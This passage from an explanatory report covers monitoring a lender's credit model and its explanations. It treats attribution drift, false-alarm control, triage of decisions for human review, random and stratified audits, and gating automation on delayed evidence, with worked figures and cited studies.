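The NDCG is 0.72 ÷ 1.04, or 0.69, and Amazon's monitor sends an alert below 0.90. If only test scores and grades change places, the live sum is 0.50 + 0.70 ÷ 1.585 + 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.97 and the NDCG is 0.93, so the monitor sends no alert even though a different input is now the most important. The score also stays at 1 if every importance falls by 90%, because the order hasn't changed. This helps to explain why rankings did so badly in the comparison by Mougan and colleagues. On census data, the ranking measure stopped responding once the new group exceeded 20% to 40% of cases.

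A lender starting today could not use either service for long. AWS closed its monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, the tool that computes the attributions closed to new customers on the same day. Google Cloud deprecated its explanation service on 16 March 2026, will shut it down a year later, and points users to open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

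AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements. It says these cover attribution drift, but gives instructions only for monitoring inputs, accuracy and bias. By default, one replacement sends an alert when more than 30% of inputs have drifted, or more than 60 of the lender's 200. Another uses a limit of 5%, or 10 inputs, and lets the operator name critical inputs that can each trigger an alert on their own. Without such a list, even the stricter rule would miss Google's incident, because it began with a single input.

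### Stable rankings while errors increased

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether attributions change when a model gets worse. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets, disturbed the test data and compared the leading inputs before and after. Gaussian noise added a random amount to each value. Uniform noise was much rougher, multiplying values by between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifting them up or down. For one comparison, they added no noise but trained models on American household spending from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, when the pandemic had changed people's behaviour.

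The rankings often stayed the same when a model's performance fell. On artificial data with Gaussian noise, the AUC of a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but its top five inputs kept the same order. On the spending data with uniform noise, a boosted-tree model lost about six points and its top five did not change either. On the untouched 2020 data, the random forest lost 1.4 points and kept its top five in order, but the boosted trees lost 2.7 points and only two of their top five stayed in place.

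Zafar and colleagues also measured false positives, people whom the model wrongly flagged, on the data from the COMPAS tool.

| False positive rate | Before | Low drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% |
| Privileged group | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% |

Under high drift, the rate rose by 32.6 percentage points in the protected group and by 26.0 points in the privileged group, so the gap widened by about 6.6 points. Both groups fared worse, and the privileged group's rate grew more in proportion, more than tripling. With Gaussian noise on this dataset, the ten leading inputs and their order stayed the same, so an auditor who checked only that ranking would have seen no reason to investigate.

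It is less certain whether the ranking was equally stable under the high drift. The table of error rates includes no attributions, and the paper doesn't specify which noise produced "high" and "low" drift. Uniform noise disturbed the random forest's ranking on this dataset, leaving only one of its top three inputs in place. If uniform noise caused the larger rise in errors, a monitor that checked the ranking could have detected it.

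Zafar and colleagues blame SHAP's focus on one case at a time, but the way they summarised the attributions seems at least as important. Under high drift, accuracy in the protected group fell by only about four points while false positives nearly doubled, so the model must have been flagging many more people in total. That changes the distribution of predictions and therefore of explanations. A ranking by average attribution size discards this information, whereas the detector from *Explanation Shift* would at least have had a change to detect. Zafar and colleagues did not test that detector, so their results are good evidence against relying on rankings and weaker evidence against monitoring explanations at all.

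Their own monitor combines several signals and calls for an audit if any one of them sounds.

- The leading inputs overlap too little with the earlier ones, or have changed places. The comparison uses SHAP and also a *surrogate*, a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model.
- A detector trained on the inputs can tell old cases from new.
- An estimate of accuracy based on the model's own confidence falls outside its normal range. If 100 applicants each have a 90% predicted chance of repaying, the estimate assumes that 90 will repay.

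The confidence estimate fails under concept drift, because the model still predicts 90% when the true figure has fallen to 70%. The surrogate is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. Gaussian noise left the random forest's AUC on the spending data practically unchanged, at 87.0%, but only two of the surrogate's top five inputs stayed in the top five. SHAP's ranking remained stable, which seems better here because the model was working as well as before.

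The combined monitor raised an alarm in all 22 comparisons that the paper reports. But every comparison contained drift, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored the same. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted a higher risk of false alarms to miss less drift. If four signals each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of days without drift, at least one will do so on about 19% of those days.

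The monitor also does not examine groups separately. The researchers counted false positives only afterwards, to judge the experiment, because counting them requires outcomes. The lender can compare refusal rates and explanations within each group without waiting for outcomes, which would have been a more direct check on the harm the researchers found.

### Two false alarms a day

Suppose the lender tests the contributions of all 200 inputs every day and treats a p-value below 1% as an alarm. Even if nothing changes, about 1% of the tests will raise an alarm by chance, an average of two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the tests are independent, 87% of days will have at least one false alarm, and staff will soon stop investigating them.

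A standard correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, so an input raises an alarm only if its p-value is 0.005% or less. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 1% a day. A less strict method limits the share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 10% divided by 200. The lender investigates that input and all those before it, and on average at most about one in ten will be a false alarm. Training one detector on all the contributions avoids most of the problem, because it replaces 200 daily tests with one.

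Correction does nothing about a second difficulty, which is that large samples make trivial differences significant. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* (KS) test compares two samples of a number by taking, at every possible cut-off, the share of each sample that lies below it. The KS statistic is the largest gap between those shares. At the 1% level, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds

1.63 × √(1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 0.016

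If 42.0% of last month's applicants and 43.7% of today's have an income contribution below −10, the test raises an alarm. If incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, the test's limit of 0.016 corresponds to a difference of about $41 in average income, or 1.6 points of score. Monday's and Saturday's applicants could easily differ by more than that. Correcting for 200 tests raises the limit only to 0.023, or $58. These alarms reflect real but slight differences between the applicants, and nobody needs to act on them.

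The detector has the same weakness. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new explanations in its test half, an AUC of 0.51 is already significant at the 1% level, though it is barely better than chance.

The lender therefore needs a threshold for the size of a change as well as for its significance. It can set this in score points, for instance with an alarm for any input whose average contribution moves by five points, which is half of Ana's shortfall and enough to matter to applicants near the pass mark. To avoid setting the limit for the KS statistic too tight, it can replay a year of ordinary days through the monitor. If the statistic stayed below 0.04 on 99 days out of 100, a limit of 0.05 would seldom cause a false alarm. The lender should then check that its limits are not too loose by planting faults in copies of the data, such as blanking one input for a tenth of applicants, and counting how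 many the monitor catches.

A threshold on the size of a change can miss serious harm to a few people. If a fault affects 2% of applicants, the KS gap across all applicants cannot exceed 0.02, however badly the data are damaged. Suppose a payroll company that supplies income data for 400 applicants a day starts sending zeros. All 400 could receive a false reason for refusal, and the KS gap within that group could be close to 1, while the overall gap stays well below 0.05.

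The lender should also run the monitor separately for each data supplier, type of employment and legally protected group it can identify. Testing each of 200 inputs separately in ten groups would produce an average of 20 false alarms a day at the 1% level, while using one detector per group would produce one every ten days. In small groups, a test can distinguish only larger changes from chance, so the lender may have to pool a week of cases for some of them.

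### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing each day with the day before detects a sudden break, such as a failed data feed, but almost never a slow change. Suppose average income falls by $2 a day. The KS gap between consecutive days is about 0.0008, far below any sensible limit. After 200 days, the average has fallen from $3,000 to $2,600, and the gap from the first day is 0.16, ten times the significance threshold. A monitor that always used the previous day as its reference would never have raised an alert.

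A fixed reference period, such as the month in which the lender approved the model, catches this drift. But after a lasting and harmless change, such as a new branch in a richer city, it triggers an alarm every day. Seasonal differences can also trigger false alarms, since applications in December may differ from those in June every year. The lender can sensibly run two comparisons, one with the previous few weeks to detect breaks and one with a fixed period to detect drift, and use the same month of an earlier year where it has enough history. It should move the fixed period only by a recorded decision, because automatic updates would absorb each small change into the reference and hide the drift.

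A *cumulative sum*, a method from factory quality control, detects slow drift sooner than a daily limit does. Each day the program measures how far the average contribution is from its reference value, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

new total = larger of 0 and (old total + today's distance − allowance)

When income falls by $2 a day, its average contribution falls by 0.08 points a day. An alarm set to go off after a five-point fall would do so on day 63. A cumulative sum with an allowance of one point and a limit of 20 would trigger the alarm on day 35, when average income has fallen by only $70. The lender would have to tune the allowance and the limit on its own past data, because a smaller allowance detects drift earlier but also causes more false alarms.

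The explanation program can remove a change from the contributions before they reach the monitor. If the program recalculates the reference applicants' average every day from that day's applications, the average contribution in the three-input model is always zero, however much incomes change. The lender can update the reference applicants for its notices, but the monitor needs contributions computed with a fixed set.

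If these comparisons covered only contributions, they would miss the swapped labels behind Ben's false notice, because the program computed the contributions correctly. The lender should also count how often it sends each reason. Suppose 45% of refusal notices used to give insufficient income as the first reason and 15% gave missed payments. If the two shares switch overnight while the contributions stay the same, the fault must be in a step between the contributions and the notice, most likely in the phrase table. But if the labels had been wrong since the system's first day, the shares would not have changed, and only a fidelity test that starts from the notice would find the error.

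## Which individual decisions should be sent to a person?

A monitor can alert the lender that this week's explanations differ from last month's, but someone still has to choose which of today's 20,000 decisions to review. *Triage* means choosing decisions for human review because a signal marks them as suspect. A simple policy of reviewing every unexplained decision would group together four different situations, and what a reviewer can do depends on the situation.

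### Four meanings of "unexplained"

The lender may have stored no explanation. Suppose the attribution program crashes while processing Clara's application, and the lender refuses her with an empty list of reasons. A reviewer can run the program again with that day's model and reference applicants if the decision record identifies them. Otherwise, the reviewer can only decide her application from scratch.

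An explanation may fail a fidelity test, as Ben's notice does. The reviewer can correct the notice and search for other refusals that used the same phrase table. The refusal can stand, because Ben scored 550.

Two methods may disagree, as they do about Ana's first reason when each compares her with a different group of applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking whether both methods explain the same output, group the inputs the same way, use the same starting point and treat absent inputs alike, and how large each one's sampling error is. The disagreement is real only if it remains after all these checks. Ana's case fails them because the two groups of applicants give the methods different starting points. An engineer should run the checks, since a loan officer can't do much with two conflicting lists of reasons.

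Finally, the explanation may be faithful but the reason implausible or forbidden. Suppose Dana scores 580 after losing 60 points because an input classes her maternity pay as irregular income. With a typical value for that input, she would score 640 and pass. The reviewer can approve her loan but also has to report the model, because it will treat the next such applicant the same way. A loss of 60 points for applying at three in the morning also needs investigating, although the time of application may turn out to predict default.

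*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes failures that a program can measure, such as low fidelity or instability, from failures that only a person can judge, such as implausibility. A lender can automate some of those judgments by listing forbidden reasons in advance and searching every explanation for them.

None of the four situations proves that the decision was wrong. Clara's explanation is missing because a program crashed, which had nothing to do with her finances. Ana's refusal, on the other hand, had a faithful explanation and was still wrong, because the credit bureau had misreported her income. A model can also make the same mistake thousands of times for a reason that anyone can see. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a phishing detector that confidently classified more than 9,800 emails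 as spam although the dataset labelled them legitimate. SHAP showed that it relied on a crude rule about formatting. (The count comes from an audit of the data's quality, so some of the labels may have been wrong.)

Stradiotti and colleagues argue that a model should withhold any prediction it cannot explain satisfactorily, because poor explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers. This is a good reason to hold back a notice that gives a false explanation, but looking for poor explanations is a poor way to find wrong decisions. The lender therefore needs separate queues for suspect explanations and suspect decisions.

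### Signals that a decision may be wrong

| Signal | How a program measures it | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Gap between the model's probabilities for the two outcomes | Ana, ten points below the threshold | Wrong data that puts an applicant far from the threshold |
| Unfamiliar input | Distance from the most similar training cases | A card balance but no card | Wrong data that looks ordinary |
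| Unusual attribution pattern | Distance between these contributions and those of past cases | A normally minor input causes most of the shortfall | A fault that has existed since launch |
| Disagreement between models | Share of separately trained models that give the other answer | Twelve of 20 models refuse and eight approve | Mistakes that all the models learned from the same data |
| High stakes | Size of the loan, or harm from a refusal | A loan for urgent medical treatment | Everything about the chance of error, since it measures only the cost |

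Disagreement between models can miss most of their errors. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) describes a method that trains several models and withholds an answer when too few of them agree. With 20 models on a German credit dataset, it withheld 16.5% of answers. The published accuracy figures imply that about half of those would have been wrong, and that these errors made up about a third of the total. On Taiwanese credit data, it withheld only 2.3% of answers. About half of those would also have been wrong, but they accounted for only about 6% of all errors because the models agreed on nearly all their mistakes.

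When two models disagree only about the reasons for a decision, that is weaker evidence that the decision is wrong than when they disagree about the decision itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, that models of different types can make the same predictions but give different attributions. If two models both refuse Ana but rank the reasons differently, the lender learns little about whether the refusal is right. If one model would approve her, the reviewer can use its explanation as the case for approval. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes using opposing explanations in this way to reduce over-reliance on the machine.

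### When a review is worth its cost

The lender should review a decision when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

If a review costs €5 and a wrong refusal costs €400, a review is worthwhile when the refusal has more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong (5 ÷ 400). At a 2% chance, the expected cost of the error is €8, so the €5 review is worthwhile, but at 1% the expected cost is only €4. The cut-off is lower when an error would cost more. If a wrong refusal would cost an applicant €2,000, the lender should review any refusal with more than a 0.25% chance of being wrong.

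Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out which cases to review when staff time is limited. If *p* is the probability that the answer should be yes, a program that picks the likelier answer is wrong with probability

min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

A prediction is most uncertain at 50%, so one threshold is set on each side of that point and the cases in between go to a person. The midpoint moves if the two errors have different costs. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender €2,000 and a wrong refusal costs €400. The midpoint is then an 83% chance of repaying, where approving and refusing the applicant each have an expected cost of about €333.

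Muric and Minton also assume that reviewers are always right. That is a strong assumption in lending, because a loan officer can't know whether an applicant with even odds will repay. A person can't always settle the cases a model is least certain about. A review helps if the person can find out something the model wasn't given, such as the income on Ana's payslips.

### Confident errors

The cost rule works only if the probability of error is accurate. A model is *calibrated* if, among the decisions to which it gives a 1% chance of error, 1% are wrong. Suppose the lender's model gives 1,000 refusals a 1% chance of error, but 5% of them are wrong. The rule sends none of them to a person, and the 50 wrong refusals cost €20,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost €5,000. If the model instead overestimates the chance of error, the lender wastes at most €5 per case on unnecessary review.

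Confident errors do the most damage because the rule never selects them for review. If the payroll company starts reporting zero income for 400 applicants a day who have jobs, the model may refuse them with near certainty. A reviewer could find the fault by looking at a payslip, but ranking by confidence puts these cases at the bottom of the list. The lender can't discover the errors from the cases it reviews, or from repayment records, because the people it refuses have no loan to repay. It therefore has to check some confident decisions at random.

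*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The models were less certain on average when they were wrong, so deferring uncertain cases to a person would catch some errors. But the models also made highly confident predictions of failure on difficult questions. The paper calls for further investigation before anyone uses such a system where a confident prediction of failure could harm a student.

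### What one signal finds in 20,000 decisions

Suppose 200 of the day's 20,000 decisions are wrong. A signal catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct decisions | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| Total | 516 | 19,484 | 20,000 |

The lender reviews 516 cases and finds an error in 120 of them, or 23%. The signal flags only 2% of correct decisions, but most of the cases it flags are still correct, because there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. If the lender improved its model until only 20 decisions were wrong, the same signal would flag 412 cases, and reviewers would find errors in 12 of them, about 3%.

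Reviewing the flagged cases is still very good value even though only 23% of them contain errors. Reviewing 516 cases chosen at random would find about five errors. At five minutes each, the 516 flagged cases take 43 hours, so the lender needs five or six reviewers instead of the 208 it would need to read everything. The reviews cost €2,580 and prevent €48,000 of harm if all the errors are wrong refusals and the reviewers correct every one they open.

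The 80 missed errors cost another €32,000 a day. Only 0.4% of the unflagged decisions are wrong, well below the cut-off of 1.25%, so under the rule the lender shouldn't review them unless another signal narrows them down. The lender also doesn't know how many errors the signal missed, because its reviewers would have found the same 120 errors if the signal had missed 800 instead of 80.

### Kidneys: decide, defer or deviate

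The fullest recent test of triage comes from organ transplants. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that American organisations recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. These organisations offer each kidney to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates until someone accepts it. Offering it out of order can prevent it from being wasted, but passes over patients with higher priority.

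Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, used past offers to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within its first 100 offers. They counted an unnecessary departure from the normal order of offers as half as harmful as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it. A kidney should therefore leave the normal order if its chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds.

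The system used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule had a 99% confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that patients had accepted early. A model recommended an action only if the whole interval was above or below two-thirds. For example, it recommended offering the kidney out of order if the interval was 3% to 7%, but abstained if it was 49% to 71%. If only one model made a recommendation, the system followed it. The system deferred the decision if both models abstained or if they contradicted each other.

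| Result for 21,574 test kidneys | Kidneys | Rules correct | Black box correct on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models recommended the same action | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the decision tree made a recommendation | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest rules made a recommendation | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

A recommendation counted as correct if it matched how quickly patients had accepted the kidney in the past. Where only one readable model made a recommendation, the black box was correct more often. Even where both readable models agreed, they were wrong about 15% of the time.

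From the table, the system also seems to have deferred the wrong cases first. It decided 3,060 kidneys using one model's prediction and got 42% of them wrong, while the black box got 30% of the deferred kidneys wrong. Deferring those 3,060 as well would have raised the deferrals from 6.5% to 20.6% of all kidneys and reduced the average penalty for errors by about 5%. The 5% estimate uses the black box in place of human reviewers, because no person examined the deferred kidneys.

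Pollack and colleagues then had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with 20 medical papers and guidance documents. The agent kept 62 rules (decide), referred 43 to doctors (defer) and proposed the opposite action for eight (deviate). Six of those eight concerned high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The models had learned from past refusals that such kidneys are hard to place, but newer studies suggest that the injury does not necessarily shorten how long a transplant lasts. The explanation was faithful but its reason was outdated, and a check on confidence alone would not have flagged it.

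The two models had resolved 20,181 kidneys. Under a hypothetical policy based on the agent's advice, 17,471 of them (86.6%) would stay eligible for automation. A person would examine the other 2,710 and the 1,393 already deferred, which together make up 19% of all the kidneys. The audit sent back 32% of the cases that rested on one model and 10% of those on which both agreed.

The figure of 17,471 illustrates the procedure and does not establish how many kidney cases are safe to automate. The agent chose its own literature and wrote its own criteria, its instructions encouraged it to keep or reverse rules, and clinicians have not validated its advice. Reading 113 rules is still far less work than reading 21,574 cases, and a lender could save work in the same way if its model were made of readable rules.

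### Training a model to abstain

The kidney system abstains according to a formula that its designers applied after training, but a model can also learn from examples when to abstain. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a text model to answer yes, no or "TBD", with TBD for cases that lacked enough evidence for either answer. A lender could apply the TBD label to past applications that its staff set aside because a document was missing. Unlike a confidence threshold, the model might then learn to distinguish incomplete applications, which a reviewer can complete, from complete ones with even odds, which a reviewer can't resolve.

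The model answered 82.6% of 44,597 test cases correctly. Its F1 score was 0.85 for "no", 0.83 for "yes" and 0.80 for "TBD", so it was worst at identifying the cases it should defer. On separate validation data, the probabilities it gave differed from the observed rates by an average of 3.4 percentage points, nearly three times the lender's cut-off of 1.25%. A model with errors that large can't reliably separate the decisions worth a €5 review from the rest.

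A model's accuracy can matter less than how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. A policy used each agent's stated confidence to select which answers went to a clinician. Two agents were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, the first needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers and the second 29.6%. Both shares include a safety margin, because held-out cases had to support the target statistically. At 20,000 decisions a day, the difference would be 1,920 reviews a day.

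### Do explanations find errors that confidence misses?

Unusual contributions would be useful for choosing which decisions to send to a person if they pointed to wrong decisions. Few studies have tested an explanation signal directly against confidence, and the clearest comparison used images. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a set of pixels such that small changes to all the other pixels cannot alter the model's answer. For one model that reads handwritten digits, this set averaged 177 pixels when the model was right and 399 when it was wrong.

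Wu and colleagues then took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of two datasets, digits and traffic signs. The size of the explanation was "competitive" with confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used both signals was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. They scored the separate signals by a different measure, so these percentages don't show how much the explanation added to confidence. Half the answers in the test were wrong, compared with 1% of the lender's decisions. If the classifier judged 82% of the lender's correct decisions and 82% of its wrong ones accurately, it would flag 3,564 correct decisions a day to find 164 errors.

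Explanation size was better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.98 for traffic signs shown to the digit model.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested whether ordinary triage signals find bad explanations. They had people who knew football rate 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot, with five ratings per explanation. In separating good explanations from bad, confidence had an AUC of 0.46 and unfamiliarity of the input had an AUC of 0.39, both worse than chance. A program called REX, which learned from the ratings and also used measures of fidelity and stability, reached 0.64, but it would still produce many false alarms. The raters judged whether an explanation seemed right to them, so a persuasive but false one could have scored well. These results support keeping separate queues for explanations and decisions, but they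 don't show that REX would find a wrong refusal.

Explanations have not helped people much either. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people correctly judged a model's wrong answers about everyday images 60.8% of the time when they saw only the model's confidence, and between 59.4% and 60.4% of the time when they saw one of three kinds of attribution map. Seeing three similar images from the training data raised this to 63.3%. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attributions for mislabelled training images looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label or the wrong one, and people relied on the predicted label rather than the attributions.

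In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), language models rated their own performance in several ways, and for most models confidence was not the best predictor of failure. Ratings of effort added the most information. A lending model can't rate its effort, but the lender could adapt a design from *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). In that design, a second model receives the original inputs and their SHAP contributions and estimates how uncertain the first model's answer is.

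To test whether the contributions help, the lender can train this second model with and without them, allow each version 516 reviews a day, and count the errors each one finds. If the version with contributions finds 130 wrong refusals and the other finds 120, the contributions save €4,000 a day. The test needs past decisions that someone has checked, including some that no signal had flagged.

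## How many decisions must be checked to vouch for the rest?

The lender can't use a review of the flagged cases to work out how many errors remain among the 19,484 unflagged decisions, because the signal flagged cases for being unlike the rest.

A *random audit* can answer the question. People review decisions drawn by chance, with a known probability, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the lender draws 500 of the unflagged cases, it should expect to find about two errors if the unflagged cases contain 80, and about 20 if they contain 800.

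### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, each decision is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* decisions in the sample are correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditor wants the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

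*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the *rule of three*. If the auditor checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. At the invented lender, that could still be 200 wrong decisions a day. The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, so a lender making two million a day would need to check the same 300 to reach the same limit. At five minutes and €5 per decision, checking 300 takes 25 hours and costs €1,500.

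The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports no side effects. If the lender's reviewers catch only half the errors in the decisions they check, the limit doubles to 2%, or 400 decisions a day. The lender can measure the share they catch by adding cases with known errors to the decisions under review.

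The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that guarantees for a fixed sample may fail if the results influence when the auditor stops. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. An auditor who discards any sample with an error and draws another, up to five samples in all, has a 22% chance of getting one without errors. An auditor who wants to stop early can instead use a *confidence sequence*, a range for the error rate that stays valid whenever the audit ends.

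Even with a good system, a random sample will often contain errors. If 80 of the 19,484 unflagged decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 71% chance of including at least one error. If it includes exactly one, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. The lender will usually learn more by auditing 100 unflagged decisions a day for a month. If it finds 12 errors in those 3,000 decisions, its estimate of the error rate is 0.4%, with a 95% range of 0.2% to 0.7%, or roughly 40 to 136 errors a day.

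### Faults too rare for a sample

If a fault affects a share *r* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Fault affects | Decisions affected a day | Chance that 300 include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3% | 30,000 |

At 300 audits a day, the last sample would take 100 days, during which the fault would affect about 200 applicants. The lender could pool the results only if the system stayed the same throughout. Random audits are therefore a poor way to look for rare faults. A program that checks every record for a known kind of fault will do better, but somebody has to think of the fault beforehand.

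### Small groups and large loans

A fault can be common in a small group but rare overall. The payroll company that supplies income data for 400 applicants a day accounts for 2% of decisions, so a random 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six are correct, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group.

*Stratified sampling* solves this by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The lender can sample small groups more heavily, and also large loans, where an error costs more. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each error it finds as

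1 ÷ probability that the audit would select the case

Suppose the lender audits 200 of 1,000 large loan applications and finds ten errors, then audits 100 of the other 19,000 applications and finds one. The raw rate is 11 errors in 300, or 3.7%. But each error found among the large loans represents five, and the one found among the other loans represents 190. The weighted total is 50 + 190 = 240 errors, or 1.2% of all decisions. Most of that estimate comes from one error. The 95% range for the other loans runs from about five errors to more than 1,000, so their error count is much less certain than the count for large loans.

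The inspector general of the US health department used this method in HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The study covered 15 large insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Doctors often need an insurer's approval before treatment, and reviewers checked a random sample of the requests that these insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. (The study did not single out automated denials.)

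| Insurers | Eligible denials | Audited | Denials represented by each audited case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the most denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four medium-sized | 4,582 | 77 | 60 |
| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

The inspectors sampled a smaller share of denials from the two largest insurers to spare them paperwork. Those insurers issued 42% of the denials but made up only 20% of the sample, so an unweighted average would have given them less than half the weight they should have had. After weighting the sample of 247 denials, the inspectors estimated that 13.3% of all denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. That is about 1,631 patients in a week.

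A random audit can also help find errors outside the sample. In a parallel sample of refused payments, one $108 claim for physical therapy had failed because the insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for the provider. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspectors asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

Triage and random audits can share one review team. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people review every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold and spot-check a random share of the others. If that share is 5%, each error found by spot check represents 20 errors above the threshold, of which 19 have probably escaped. The program raises the threshold when a spot check finds an error, and lowers it slightly when reviewers find an error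 below it. If the lender will tolerate 10% of errors escaping, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall. The threshold therefore tends to settle where reviewers find 170 errors below it for every one they find by spot check. Adding the 20 errors which that spot check represents gives 190, of which 19, or 10%, escape.

Gibbs and colleagues prove a limit on how far the long-run share of escaped errors can be from the target. The limit holds for any data, no matter how bad the confidence scores are.

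distance from target ≤ (1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check probability) ÷ expected number of errors

With a step size of 0.01 and a 5% spot check, the numerator of the bound is 120, so after 6,000 errors the share can be at most two percentage points from the target. A lender with 200 errors a day reaches 6,000 in a month, but one with 20 a day needs 300 days, so the guarantee is weakest for the most accurate systems. The proof also assumes that the reviewer is always right, and the program needs each review's result before it can adjust the threshold.

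### Evidence that arrives late

Often nobody can tell, on the day a decision is made, whether it was right. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied this problem for payment companies, which approve a transaction, block it or send it to an analyst. They may not learn for weeks whether the transaction was fraudulent. The paper first proves that past data alone cannot guarantee that today's automated decisions are safe.

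1. Collect everything the company knows this morning, including all transactions and scores, the cases its auditors drew, and every outcome that has arrived.
2. Take any procedure that uses only this information and lets the model decide some of today's cases alone.
3. Imagine a world in which all those decisions will prove correct, and another in which all of them will prove wrong. Everything collected in step 1 is identical in both.
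4. Because the procedure has the same information in both worlds, it automates the same cases. Its current error risk is zero in one world and 100% in the other.
5. No promise to keep the risk below some limit short of 100% can hold in both, unless the procedure automates nothing.

The proof holds even though the world in which every decision is wrong is far-fetched. Old outcomes are evidence about today only if the company assumes some limit on how fast the risk can change. The company still needs that assumption if it audits more old cases or adds drift alarms, which can miss a change in how the inputs relate to fraud.

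Deng therefore makes the assumption explicit and includes it in a test that the company repeats each period.

1. Auditors check every case with the same known probability, whatever its score.
2. The program uses only audited outcomes that are old enough to have arrived, which Deng calls mature.
3. For each possible score threshold, it counts the audits and errors in a period chosen without looking at the errors, and calculates the average age of the evidence.
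4. It calculates an upper limit for the past error rate and adds an allowance for age. It permits automation only if

   upper limit + (allowance per period × average age) ≤ highest acceptable error rate

5. It automates the largest range of scores that passes for approval, and the largest that passes for blocking. If nothing passes, it automates nothing.
6. If the two ranges overlap, it keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking.
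7. People decide the remaining cases, and the company counts audits of automated cases as part of the same workload.

One day's record from a dataset of online payments illustrates the test. Auditors had found 85 frauds in 6,643 mature cases, or 1.28%, and the evidence was 15 days old on average. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, well above the observed rate because it had to hold for every threshold and every day at once. The company accepted up to 2% fraud and made no allowance for the age of the evidence, so the range passed. The model approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions, and 1.48% of those later proved fraudulent. People reviewed 798 transactions, of which 490 were undecided cases and 308 were audits of automatic decisions. The range would have failed if the company had assumed that risk rose by just 0.007 percentage points a day.

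The main results come from three public datasets.

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share audited at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Highest acceptable fraud rate among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
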